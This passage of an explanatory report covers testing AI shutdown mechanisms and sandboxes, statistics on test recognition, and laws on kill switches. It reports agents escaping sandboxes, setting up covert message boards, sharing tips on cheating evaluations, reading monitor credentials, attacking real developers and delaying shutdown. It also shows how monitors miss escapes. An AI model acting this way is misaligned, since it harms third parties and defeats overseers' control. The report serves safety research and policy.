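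It may be easier to have fewer services to check. An evaluation with a fixed list of software can give each agent its own copy, so that agents have no shared store where they could leave messages. After the incident, OpenAI removed the store from this research environment.

Testers should check the tasks as well as the barrier. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. This is difficult for hacking tasks, because testers may not know whether a weakness can be exploited until someone has exploited it. In these tasks, evaluators can give the agent an accepted way to report that a task looks impossible. OpenAI is now training its models with graders that reward such reports. However, some agents will give up on tasks they could have solved, and the evaluation will then understate their ability.

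### Keep independent protections on

Evaluators have good reason to switch off some protections. A filter that blocks hacking requests would have prevented Anthropic's three main incidents, but it would also have kept the evaluations from measuring hacking ability.

But most protections outside the model do not affect what the test measures. Testers can block all traffic to addresses the task does not need, or have a monitor read the agents' records and alert a person, without changing the task. OpenAI could have run its reasoning monitors on ExploitGym without making any task harder.

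This is less clear for internet access, because an agent that can look things up and download tools may be more capable. AISI has not banned internet access, but it is building controls that allow particular connections and will require evaluators to justify access each time they grant it.

The remaining protections also have to be independent of one another. OpenAI's store supplied software, had a route to the internet and gave agents a place to exchange messages, so flaws in that one service weakened several barriers at once. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents with access to a monitor's credentials may be able to switch it off or prevent it from detecting their activity.

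A protection that testers switch off also needs a time limit. The Chernobyl test plan allowed staff to block the emergency cooling, but nobody reconnected it when the test was delayed. In an AI evaluation, the filters could switch back on automatically at a set time, so that a delayed or abandoned test does not leave an unfiltered model available.

### Decide in advance when to abort

An abort condition works best if it names something people can observe. For a hacking evaluation, testers might agree to stop if they see any traffic to an unapproved address, any message between agents that should be working alone, or any new administrator account on a shared service. All three had occurred in OpenAI's research environment by the end of June. If someone had been watching for them under a rule like this, the responders on 27 June would not have had to judge how serious the scan was.

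The Chernobyl test plan already contained a suitable stopping condition, because it specified the reactor's power during the test. When the power fell far below that level, the operators were no longer running the approved test. But they had waited half a day to run it, and people who have waited that long tend to want to finish. That is a good reason to agree on stopping conditions beforehand and to give the authority to stop to someone who does not need the results.

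Strict conditions will stop some evaluations for harmless reasons, such as a misdirected request for a software update, which would count as traffic to an unapproved address. Repeating an interrupted evaluation will take more computing time and cause some delay, but Hugging Face had no way to undo the copying of its code.

Before the evaluation starts, responders need to test the stop procedure with a drill in the same environment, which would show whether they can find and halt every run. OpenAI said in August that it would review the stop conditions it agrees on with outside testers.

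### Confirm that everything is back as it was

A test can leave a protection switched off, as one apparently did at Three Mile Island, or leave something behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 collections in the store agents had used for messages. By then, agents running a different model had used the leftover signing material described earlier.

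In AISI's evaluation, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another developer's model had left in public view. Some later runs were therefore more dangerous than the first, even though the testers had changed nothing. Testers can prevent this by giving every run a new environment and searching outside services for anything the previous run left there.

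For each protection that testers switch off, a written checklist can name the person who has to switch it back on and a second person who checks that it works. The second person should test the protection directly, because a control panel may show a filter as active when requests no longer pass through it. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered one of the valve lights, but anyone who tried to pump water through the emergency lines would have found the valves closed.

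The model may be the hardest thing to restore. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and it reports that the training sometimes rewarded probing the environment and using improvised channels. Responders erased the messages when they rebuilt the store, but the model had not changed, and its agents had a new board running on 8 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also used an outside wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in evaluations. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

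## How far a passed test predicts a real emergency

An operator may run a long series of stop drills without causing harm and find that the stop works every time. How well that record predicts the stop's performance in a real emergency depends on the number of drills and how closely they resembled a real emergency.

If the stop fails with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

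(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n drills without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean drills, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000, or 82 years at one a day. If one drill fails, the 1% bound takes about 475 drills instead of 300. If the operator then repairs the fault, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier drills tested a different mechanism.

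Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the mechanism has to act. An emergency stop needed twice a year would fail about once in 50 years. But if an operator runs 10,000 tasks a day and agents try to leave the sandbox in 3.1% of them, a barrier that fails 1% of the time would let about three agents out every day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean record should change someone's mind. If a person initially considers it equally likely that a model produces harmful output in 1% or 0.5% of runs, 520 clean runs move the odds to about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 runs move the odds only to 1.3 to 1. A clean record that provides strong evidence about common failures can therefore provide almost none about rare ones.

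Harder tests help more than extra easy ones. In one of Kaur's examples, an unsafe system fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time. A single pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine, which would take about 4,400 clean runs in the 0.1% case. A difficult shutdown drill would include queued payments, helpers with their own keys and programs that restart themselves, because an incomplete shutdown would probably miss at least one of them.

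These calculations assume that the runs are roughly independent. Three hundred drills in one afternoon with the same agent, job and server mostly repeat one test. Kaur adds that a model may settle on a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. If that strategy is to accept every stop order, later acceptances provide almost no new evidence.

### Suspecting a test and recognising one

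According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of the runs in one test that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

That figure looks devastating for the test, but suspicion is useful to a model only if it is rarer in real use. Let s be the share of tests in which a model suspects a test, and r the share of real tasks in which it does. On an even mix of the two, a model that relied on its suspicion alone would be right with probability

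(1 + s − r)/2

If s and r are both 96%, the result is 50%, no better than chance. If s stays at 96% but r is 1%, the result is 97.5%. UK AISI's finding gives s but not r.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where both numbers are available. Using a tool that reads a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. By the formula, this signal alone would correctly distinguish tests from real use at least 62% of the time, although part of the gap between the two rates may come from comparing programming problems with ordinary conversations.

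Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, avoided that problem by comparing the same kind of work. They summarised the tasks in records of their institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran those tasks again in a simulation where another model played the user and made up the computer's replies. Shown one real record and one simulated record, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

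The same models did far better when the test gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two reasons a model may suspect a test. It may notice that its environment is artificial, for example because a file has implausible contents. A better simulation removes this clue, but the model may still notice that the task is unusual, since few people ask a coding assistant to do sensitive work inside an AI company.

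These were 2025 models, and newer ones are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about every record and combined the answers into a score for how test-like it seemed. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real record 76% to 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

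### How much a recognised test can hide

A model can behave completely differently in tests and in real use only if it can recognise nearly all of the tests.

Let p be the failure rate in tests and q the failure rate in reality. Imagine a lazy judge who looks at the record of a run and asks only whether the failure occurred. If it did, the judge guesses "real". If it did not, the judge guesses "test". On an even mix of real runs and tests, this judge is right with probability

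½q + ½(1 − p) = ½ + (q − p)/2

The best possible judge, who uses every clue in the record, must be at least as good as the lazy one. If the best judge is right with probability a, then a ≥ ½ + (q − p)/2, and so

q − p ≤ 2a − 1

Swapping the lazy judge's two guesses gives the same limit on p − q, so the failure rates can differ by at most 2a − 1. If a = 0.5, nobody can tell tests from reality, and the rates must be equal. If a = 0.7, a model that never fails in tests could still fail 40% of the time in reality.

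Adding this to the 3/n rule shows how little extra drills can do about a recognisable test.

| How often the best judge is right | Highest real failure rate after 300 clean tests | After 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 55% | 11% | 10% |
| 60% | 21% | 20% |
| 70% | 41% | 40% |
| 90% | 81% | 80% |

The quantity 2a − 1, where a is the best judge's accuracy, is the total variation distance, which *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines as the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) applies it to telling an original AI system from a tampered one, and shows that n independent observations can increase the distance at most n-fold. If the best judge is right 51% of the time with one record, the distance is 2%. Ten such records could raise the distance to as much as 20%, and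 the accuracy to 60%. Agents that share their observations, as OpenAI's did on their message board, may therefore recognise a test that none of them could recognise alone.

The limit is hard to use because nobody can measure *a* directly. Testers can measure how well a particular model or person does, but a better judge may exist. If they measure 0.7 and the best judge would reach 0.8, the real failure rate could be 60%. A measured value near 0.5, like the one for the simulated coding tasks, is encouraging but does not prove that *a* is low.

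The wording of the question also affects the measurement. *EvalDetectBench* found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model. The paper also had to assume that models answer honestly, but a model that hides its ability to recognise tests would make the tests look more realistic than they are.

High scores are easier to interpret. If a judge ranks a test record as more test-like than a real one with probability A, the best possible judge can correctly classify at least 1 − √((1 − A)/2) of an even mix of the two. For A = 0.89, that is about 77%, so a system could pass every test in such a set and still fail in 53% of real cases, and possibly more. The real and test records in the set that scored 0.89 also differ in subject matter, which makes them easier to tell apart than records from a carefully matched drill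 would be.

### What models do when they suspect a test

The limit is a worst case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside the test. Evidence on how models behave when they recognise a test is mixed, and the effect isn't always in the expected direction.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since people tend to assume that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. A model that thinks a hacking test is measuring how far it can get might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use,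 so the tests were useful for comparing models.

Other experiments found the opposite effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about their situation, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. Tests of such a model would understate how often it misbehaves in real use. They give an invented example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%, but in 25% of real use.

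An average over many conditions can completely hide a difference between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in realistic conditions. One proof uses two models. The first always behaves well in test-like conditions and never in realistic ones, while the second behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50% on an even mix of the two conditions, so testers have to report results for each condition separately to see the difference.

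A model can also mistake reality for a test, which is worse if it is about to do damage. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 wrote during UK AISI's July evaluation that GitHub, the website where programmers share code, was probably real, but still treated two real developers as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

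Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. The same applies to a stop drill, because an agent that ignores the order when it thinks it is in a drill may also mistake a real emergency for a drill.

An operator needs a model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks it of Claude. In Anthropic's internal audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of the records showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed. The 43% would include any records where the model took extra care because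 it suspected a test, as well as any where it took extra risks.

### A different harness around the same model

Even if the model can't tell a test from reality, the test may use a different set-up from the one in service, and the harness and system prompt can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In the evaluation that OpenAI built after the July break-in, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, much like the drop described earlier for OpenAI's coding product.

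These experiments were preliminary, and "can drop" probably describes the better cases. But a difference that large matters more than most improvements to the test. If a model compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs in the research set-up, it would do so in fewer than 0.2% of runs in the product. Results from the research set-up would therefore badly overstate the danger to ChatGPT's customers, while results from the product would badly understate it inside OpenAI's research environment, where the break-in started.

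The monitoring around an agent can also fall out of date. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. When a company replaces a model, its monitors keep applying rules written for the old model until somebody updates them. Staff also add exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. Because a rule for a rare emergency will usually have caught nothing, this habit can remove the rules that matter most.

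Small misunderstandings can have the same effect. OpenAI describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A detection test run the day before would have passed, because the alerts were still on.

A test result needs a record of the set-up that produced it, including the model version, system prompt, harness, tools, permissions and monitor. If the operator uses one model in several set-ups, each set-up needs its own test. Testing only the most dangerous set-up takes less work, but operators may not know which one that is until they have compared them.

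### Models stronger than the ones in the test

A shutdown mechanism or sandbox may stay in place for years, while developers replace their models every few months. Test results can go out of date quickly, as tests of a monitor show. UK AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, earlier models escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without an alert in fewer than 15% of the attempts they made, while the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 45%.

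An operator who had tested this monitor only on earlier models would have expected it to miss fewer than one in six escape attempts, but it missed almost half of those by Mythos 5.2. It still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Refusals provide some protection, but not against an agent that is already trying to escape.

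A monitor that does read a model's reasoning may have less to read, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do this with problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the same test managed only six-minute problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

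Testing is even harder when a stop is meant to act only on a model more capable than any that exists. Conitzer (2026) discusses such a stop in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Developers would give an AI the main goal of shutting itself down and a secondary goal of doing useful work until it could. They would put the AI in a sandbox inside a second sandbox, with a shutdown button between the two. The inner sandbox would be just weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it, and the outer one would be as strong as possible.

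For example, the developers could have the AI shut down when it visits a particular public website. Once the AI gained unrestricted access to the web, it could reach its main goal of being shut down by visiting that site, and would have no reason to use the access for anything else.

A test on a current model can't show that a shutdown button outside the inner sandbox would work. If the model isn't able to get out, it stays inside and does its work whether or not the button is broken. Engineers can test the button with an ordinary program. They can also weaken the inner sandbox until a current model can get out, and see whether it goes straight to the button.

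That second test would be worth running, because Conitzer worries that a model trained to complete every objective might finish its other work before shutting down. Some models already do something similar, like the one described earlier that postponed a shutdown because it had not submitted its fix. But a pass would show only that this model shuts down when it can. A more capable model might spend time making sure its shutdown could not fail, and change a great deal in the world in the process.

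Conitzer also doubts whether people would respect the result. If the AI shut itself down, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on. Repeating this would gradually remove the safeguard, and every new version would look like a success until the AI could do harm.

### Building tests from real use

The most direct way to make a test harder to recognise is to build it from real work. The near-chance results for the simulated coding tasks are the best evidence that this helps, at least with models from 2025. On the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 rated the improved simulation less like a test than the original in 74% of cases, but it could still tell those scenarios from real use.

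OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. When the model is an agent, another model imitates its tools' replies, using a saved copy of the files and the tool replies from the original session. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these imitations can reveal to the model that it is being tested, and that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

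A recording may also contain traces of the model that made it. *EvalDetectBench* found that every model asked judged sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than sessions by other models. Replacing up to nine of the final messages with new ones did not remove the difference. Testers get a fairer result by building the test from sessions by the same family of models.

The operator can run a simpler stop drill by ordering a live agent to stop while it is doing real but unimportant work. Because the work is real, nothing reveals the drill before the order arrives. This gives good evidence about routine stops, such as cancelling a job that has become too expensive.

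An emergency, however, looks very different from ordinary work. By the time staff began to stop OpenAI's agents in July, the agents had been cooperating for days, had broken into another company and had taken control of some of OpenAI's research computers. Anyone could tell a record of that from a record of an agent reconciling invoices, so a is close to 1 and the limit rules out almost nothing. An agent that obeys every order while reconciling invoices may behave quite differently during an attack.

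Testers can bring a drill closer to a real emergency by finding conditions in which the agent misbehaves and ordering the stop at that moment. OpenAI uses other AI agents to look for such conditions, changing the task and the environment after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. An attempt to recover data would be a realistic point to start a drill, but testers would need containment strong enough to hold an agent that is already trying to get out.

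Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the activity associated with recognising tests and see whether the model behaves worse. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access, because a model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless until its release. The method is promising, but it tests an altered model, and researchers can suppress only the activity they have identified.

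### Unannounced drills

A warning can change how agents and people behave. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. If the operator announces a detection test to the agents, the monitor will have less reasoning to examine.

The limit derived earlier also applies to staff. Staff who know about a drill in advance can always tell it from an emergency, so a fast response in the drill is weak evidence of how quickly they would respond to a real emergency at three in the morning. An unannounced drill at a random time should give more realistic results. But AI companies do not appear to have published response times for either kind of drill, so the size of the difference isn't publicly known.

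After enough surprise drills, people may assume that a real alert is another drill. If a team has 50 drills for every emergency, someone who hears the alarm can reasonably put the chance of a drill at 98%. The team's suspicion would then be as high as Mythos 5.2's, and equally uninformative. This does no harm if the rule is to carry out the stop either way, and drills should measure whether people follow that rule.

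A few people still have to know about the drill so that they can call it off. They also need to ensure that the stop can reach only the chosen agents and that the staff on duty do not alarm customers or the police. If a real alert comes in, these coordinators should end the drill immediately. Otherwise, the staff would have to handle two incidents, knowing that at least one might be invented.

### Parts that do not depend on the model

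Some parts of a stop work the same way whatever the model thinks. For example, if somebody has revoked an agent's key, the server refuses the agent's request whether or not the agent suspects a test. If the test uses the same software and route as a real stop, under a similar load, *a* is close to 0.5 for that part, and the number of clean tests matters again.

These tests are also quick enough to repeat many times. If each takes a minute and ten can run at once, 30,000 take 50 hours. That many tests would support a failure rate of 0.01% for a function such as refusing a revoked key, which no realistic number of full drills could do. The tests still need some variety, because 30,000 repetitions on one version of the software may all miss the same bug.

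The same approach can't cover the whole stop chain of monitor, command and halt. Suppose tests show that the command and the halt each fail at most 0.01% of the time, but testers know only that the monitor misses at most 41% of dangerous behaviour. The chance that at least one of the three fails is at most the sum of their failure rates, or about 41%. Further tests of the halt would barely lower that limit.

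Detection depends most on the model, because an agent can hide what it is doing. The decision depends on people. The command, the halt and the confirmation can be almost independent of the model if the agent can't reach the software that carries them out. If it can reach that software, their failure rates also depend on whether it attacks them, which a test with a well-behaved agent doesn't measure.

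Operators can consider how well a test predicts a real emergency when they decide which safeguards to build. A spending limit or a key that expires after an hour works even if the monitor misses everything, and engineers can test both thousands of times without an AI model. These safeguards won't stop every kind of damage, but there is much better evidence that they work than that an agent will stop when asked.

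### Safer tests can be less revealing

Putting a test behind more barriers makes an accident less likely, but it also changes what the agent can see and do. An agent that can't reach any website has a strong clue that it is not in ordinary use. Conitzer points out that a sandbox with no connection to the world would be useless except for testing whether an AI could escape from it.

Isolation can also cause misbehaviour that would not occur elsewhere. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent could not open them because it had no internet access. After trying for a long time, it attempted to reach the internet through the company's software store. An agent with normal access would have opened the files. Isolated tests can therefore overstate how often agents break rules, and miss harm that agents would do only with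 a real connection.

OpenAI wanted agents to have a usable computer without direct contact with public sites. The software store was its compromise between isolation and realism, and agents later escaped through it. UK AISI chose more realism by allowing internet access, and its agents targeted real people. The institute has since said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

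Testers have several choices between complete isolation and an open connection:

| What the agent can reach | What the test may miss or distort | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the sandbox | Any behaviour that needs a connection; tasks may become impossible | Little, if the barrier is physical |
| Its own copy of a fixed set of software | Use of other tools and websites | A flaw in the sandbox itself |
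| Saved web pages and imitation services | Reactions to live people; errors in the imitation may reveal the test | A flaw in the service that supplies them |
| A short list of real addresses | Behaviour involving other sites | Misuse of an approved site |
| The open internet | Little | Harm to anyone online |

Saved pages and imitation services are probably best for most tests of what an agent is inclined to do. The agent can search, log in and send messages without reaching anyone, and testers can improve the imitation when a model detects that it is fake. The options in the last two rows put people outside the test at risk, so before using them testers would need a strong reason to think that the imitation was failing to reveal something important.

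How realistic a test needs to be depends on the question it is meant to answer. A server revokes a key the same way whether or not it is isolated, so testers can check revocation in full isolation and lose almost nothing. But whether an agent would attack a stranger's computer depends on what it believes about that computer, so isolation may change the result. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its simulations, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

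## What laws and official guidance ask for

AI companies mostly decide how realistic their tests are and whether to test their emergency stops. Several governments are considering laws that would require an emergency stop. But a company can have a stop and never test it, and if no outsider checks the test, the public has to trust the company's account of the result.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the attack as one reason for the bill. Another is that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut off two Anthropic models in June.

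The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule requiring large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's inference (the computation that produces its output), cut off its users, suspend a particular account or kind of use, and shut the system down. The rule would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

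The bill doesn't require anyone to test these abilities before an emergency. The Secretary might decide that "maintaining" an ability includes testing it, or might recommend drills in the voluntary standards the bill calls for.

An outside check comes only after the government orders a company to act. The company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. This is a good way to do the last step of the stop chain because the operator isn't checking itself. But it would reveal a hidden failure only after the stop had failed in an emergency.

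The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rule, and up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. However, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that finds a broken shutdown mechanism during a drill can therefore repair it without a fine, but companies have little reason to look for faults, because the 30 days start only on discovery. The introduced text sets no limit on how long a fault can stay hidden. If it required a drill every three months, a fault that arose at a random time would stay hidden for about 45 days on average.

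Read literally, the exception also covers emergency orders. If a company's stop failed when the Secretary ordered it, the company could have 30 days to repair the defect and would avoid up to $600 million in fines. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and they could fix it by limiting the exception to defects found before an order.

The government's part in stopping a system would also be slow. A company has 15 days to report an incident, and an agent taking one action every ten seconds would take almost 130,000 actions in that time. The Secretary must then determine that an incident occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company can stop its own system much sooner, so the government's order is a backup for when it doesn't. Officials could rehearse their part with an invented incident at almost no risk, but the bill doesn't provide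 for that either.

The House referred the bill to a committee. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### When a test escapes

The government could give an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The definition includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes loss of control, where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. None of these count if they happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

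Some exclusion of this kind makes sense, because otherwise a company would have to report an incident every time a model sabotaged a dummy shutdown script, and might run fewer such tests.

The sponsors cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but the attack came out of a structured test, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover it. The attack counts as an incident if the agents left the test when they left the sandbox. But the bill can also be read to treat everything they did as part of an evaluation, in which case the company has no duty to report the attack and the government has no power to order a stop.

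The definition of red-teaming supports the first reading, because it requires a controlled environment and another company's servers are not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It describes red-teaming as structured testing that is controlled, realistic and adversarial, which implies that structured testing can also be uncontrolled. A company could therefore argue that its agents were still in a test when they reached Hugging Face. The argument would be stronger for an evaluation that deliberately allowed internet access, like the one UK AISI ran in July.

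The bill's pages are stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters were probably not thinking about tests that escape, which may explain the gap. A narrower exclusion could cover only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. It would still exempt a sabotaged dummy script but not a break-in at a real company.

The bill also doesn't make clear whether it covers a company's unreleased models, such as the internal OpenAI research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It defines a covered company by the technology that the company sells access to. Even if unreleased models are covered, some of the required abilities wouldn't help with them, because cutting off users doesn't stop an agent that has no users.

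### A switch that companies control

Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models sold in the United States to have an emergency stop but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, he tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), so the Senate did not vote on the bill's merits.

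Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection is fair against a broad requirement but weaker against the House bill, which exempts all but the largest developers. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

### California's plan for regular checks

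In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, according to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation.

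A later bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. A California State Assembly committee analyzed a draft of the bill and described its shutdown provision as requiring only disclosure, not the ability to shut a model down.

California Governor Newsom returned to the idea of a "kill switch" on 18 September 2026. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) doesn't require one, but it told state officials to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. One change they had to consider was a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. The House bill has no comparable provision.

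The official summary of the resulting 85-page report, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

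Al Bayan's Arabic news report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* gives the most detailed account of the testing. It says companies would plan with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would test these procedures periodically and check that models can't resist a shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. A passed test could support the claim that models can't resist a shutdown, but only for the models and conditions tested. The report also acknowledges that it is hard to disable a model already running on servers outside the developer's control.

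State officials could act earlier than under the House bill, ordering a stop before an incident occurs if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Al Bayan.

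An outside check is less reliable if the auditor depends on the company for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The recommendations would let the state revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence. They also suggest that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who checks them. Under Newsom's September order, officials have until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organisation, so tests required by a law passed this winter might be delayed until somebody is qualified to carry them out.

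None of this is law yet. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December, he said four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). The decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "real shutdown authority" and independent verification.

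### Guidance in Britain and duties in the EU

The UK government rejected an amendment on AI shutdown, so British companies have mostly guidance to follow. The National Cyber Security Centre's August 2026 advice on sandboxes for AI agents, described earlier, has no legal force.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state matters for systems that, like a chemical plant, can do harm if they stop abruptly.

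Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before selling it, to make sure it meets the Act's requirements. These include Article 14's requirement that people be able to stop the system, so a developer has to test the stop function at least once. The Act doesn't set a schedule for drills afterwards, and for most high-risk uses the developer assesses its own compliance. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so assigning an employee who isn't allowed to stop the system would not be enough.

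Article 55 sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The article doesn't mention an emergency stop. The invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the Act wouldn't explicitly require a stop for it even if it ran on one of these models.

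The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 or later.

### A stop that traders have to maintain

Since 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required financial firms that use trading programs to have a "kill functionality", because such programs can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it is connected to. It must also know which program and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which makes it possible to cancel some orders and leave the rest.

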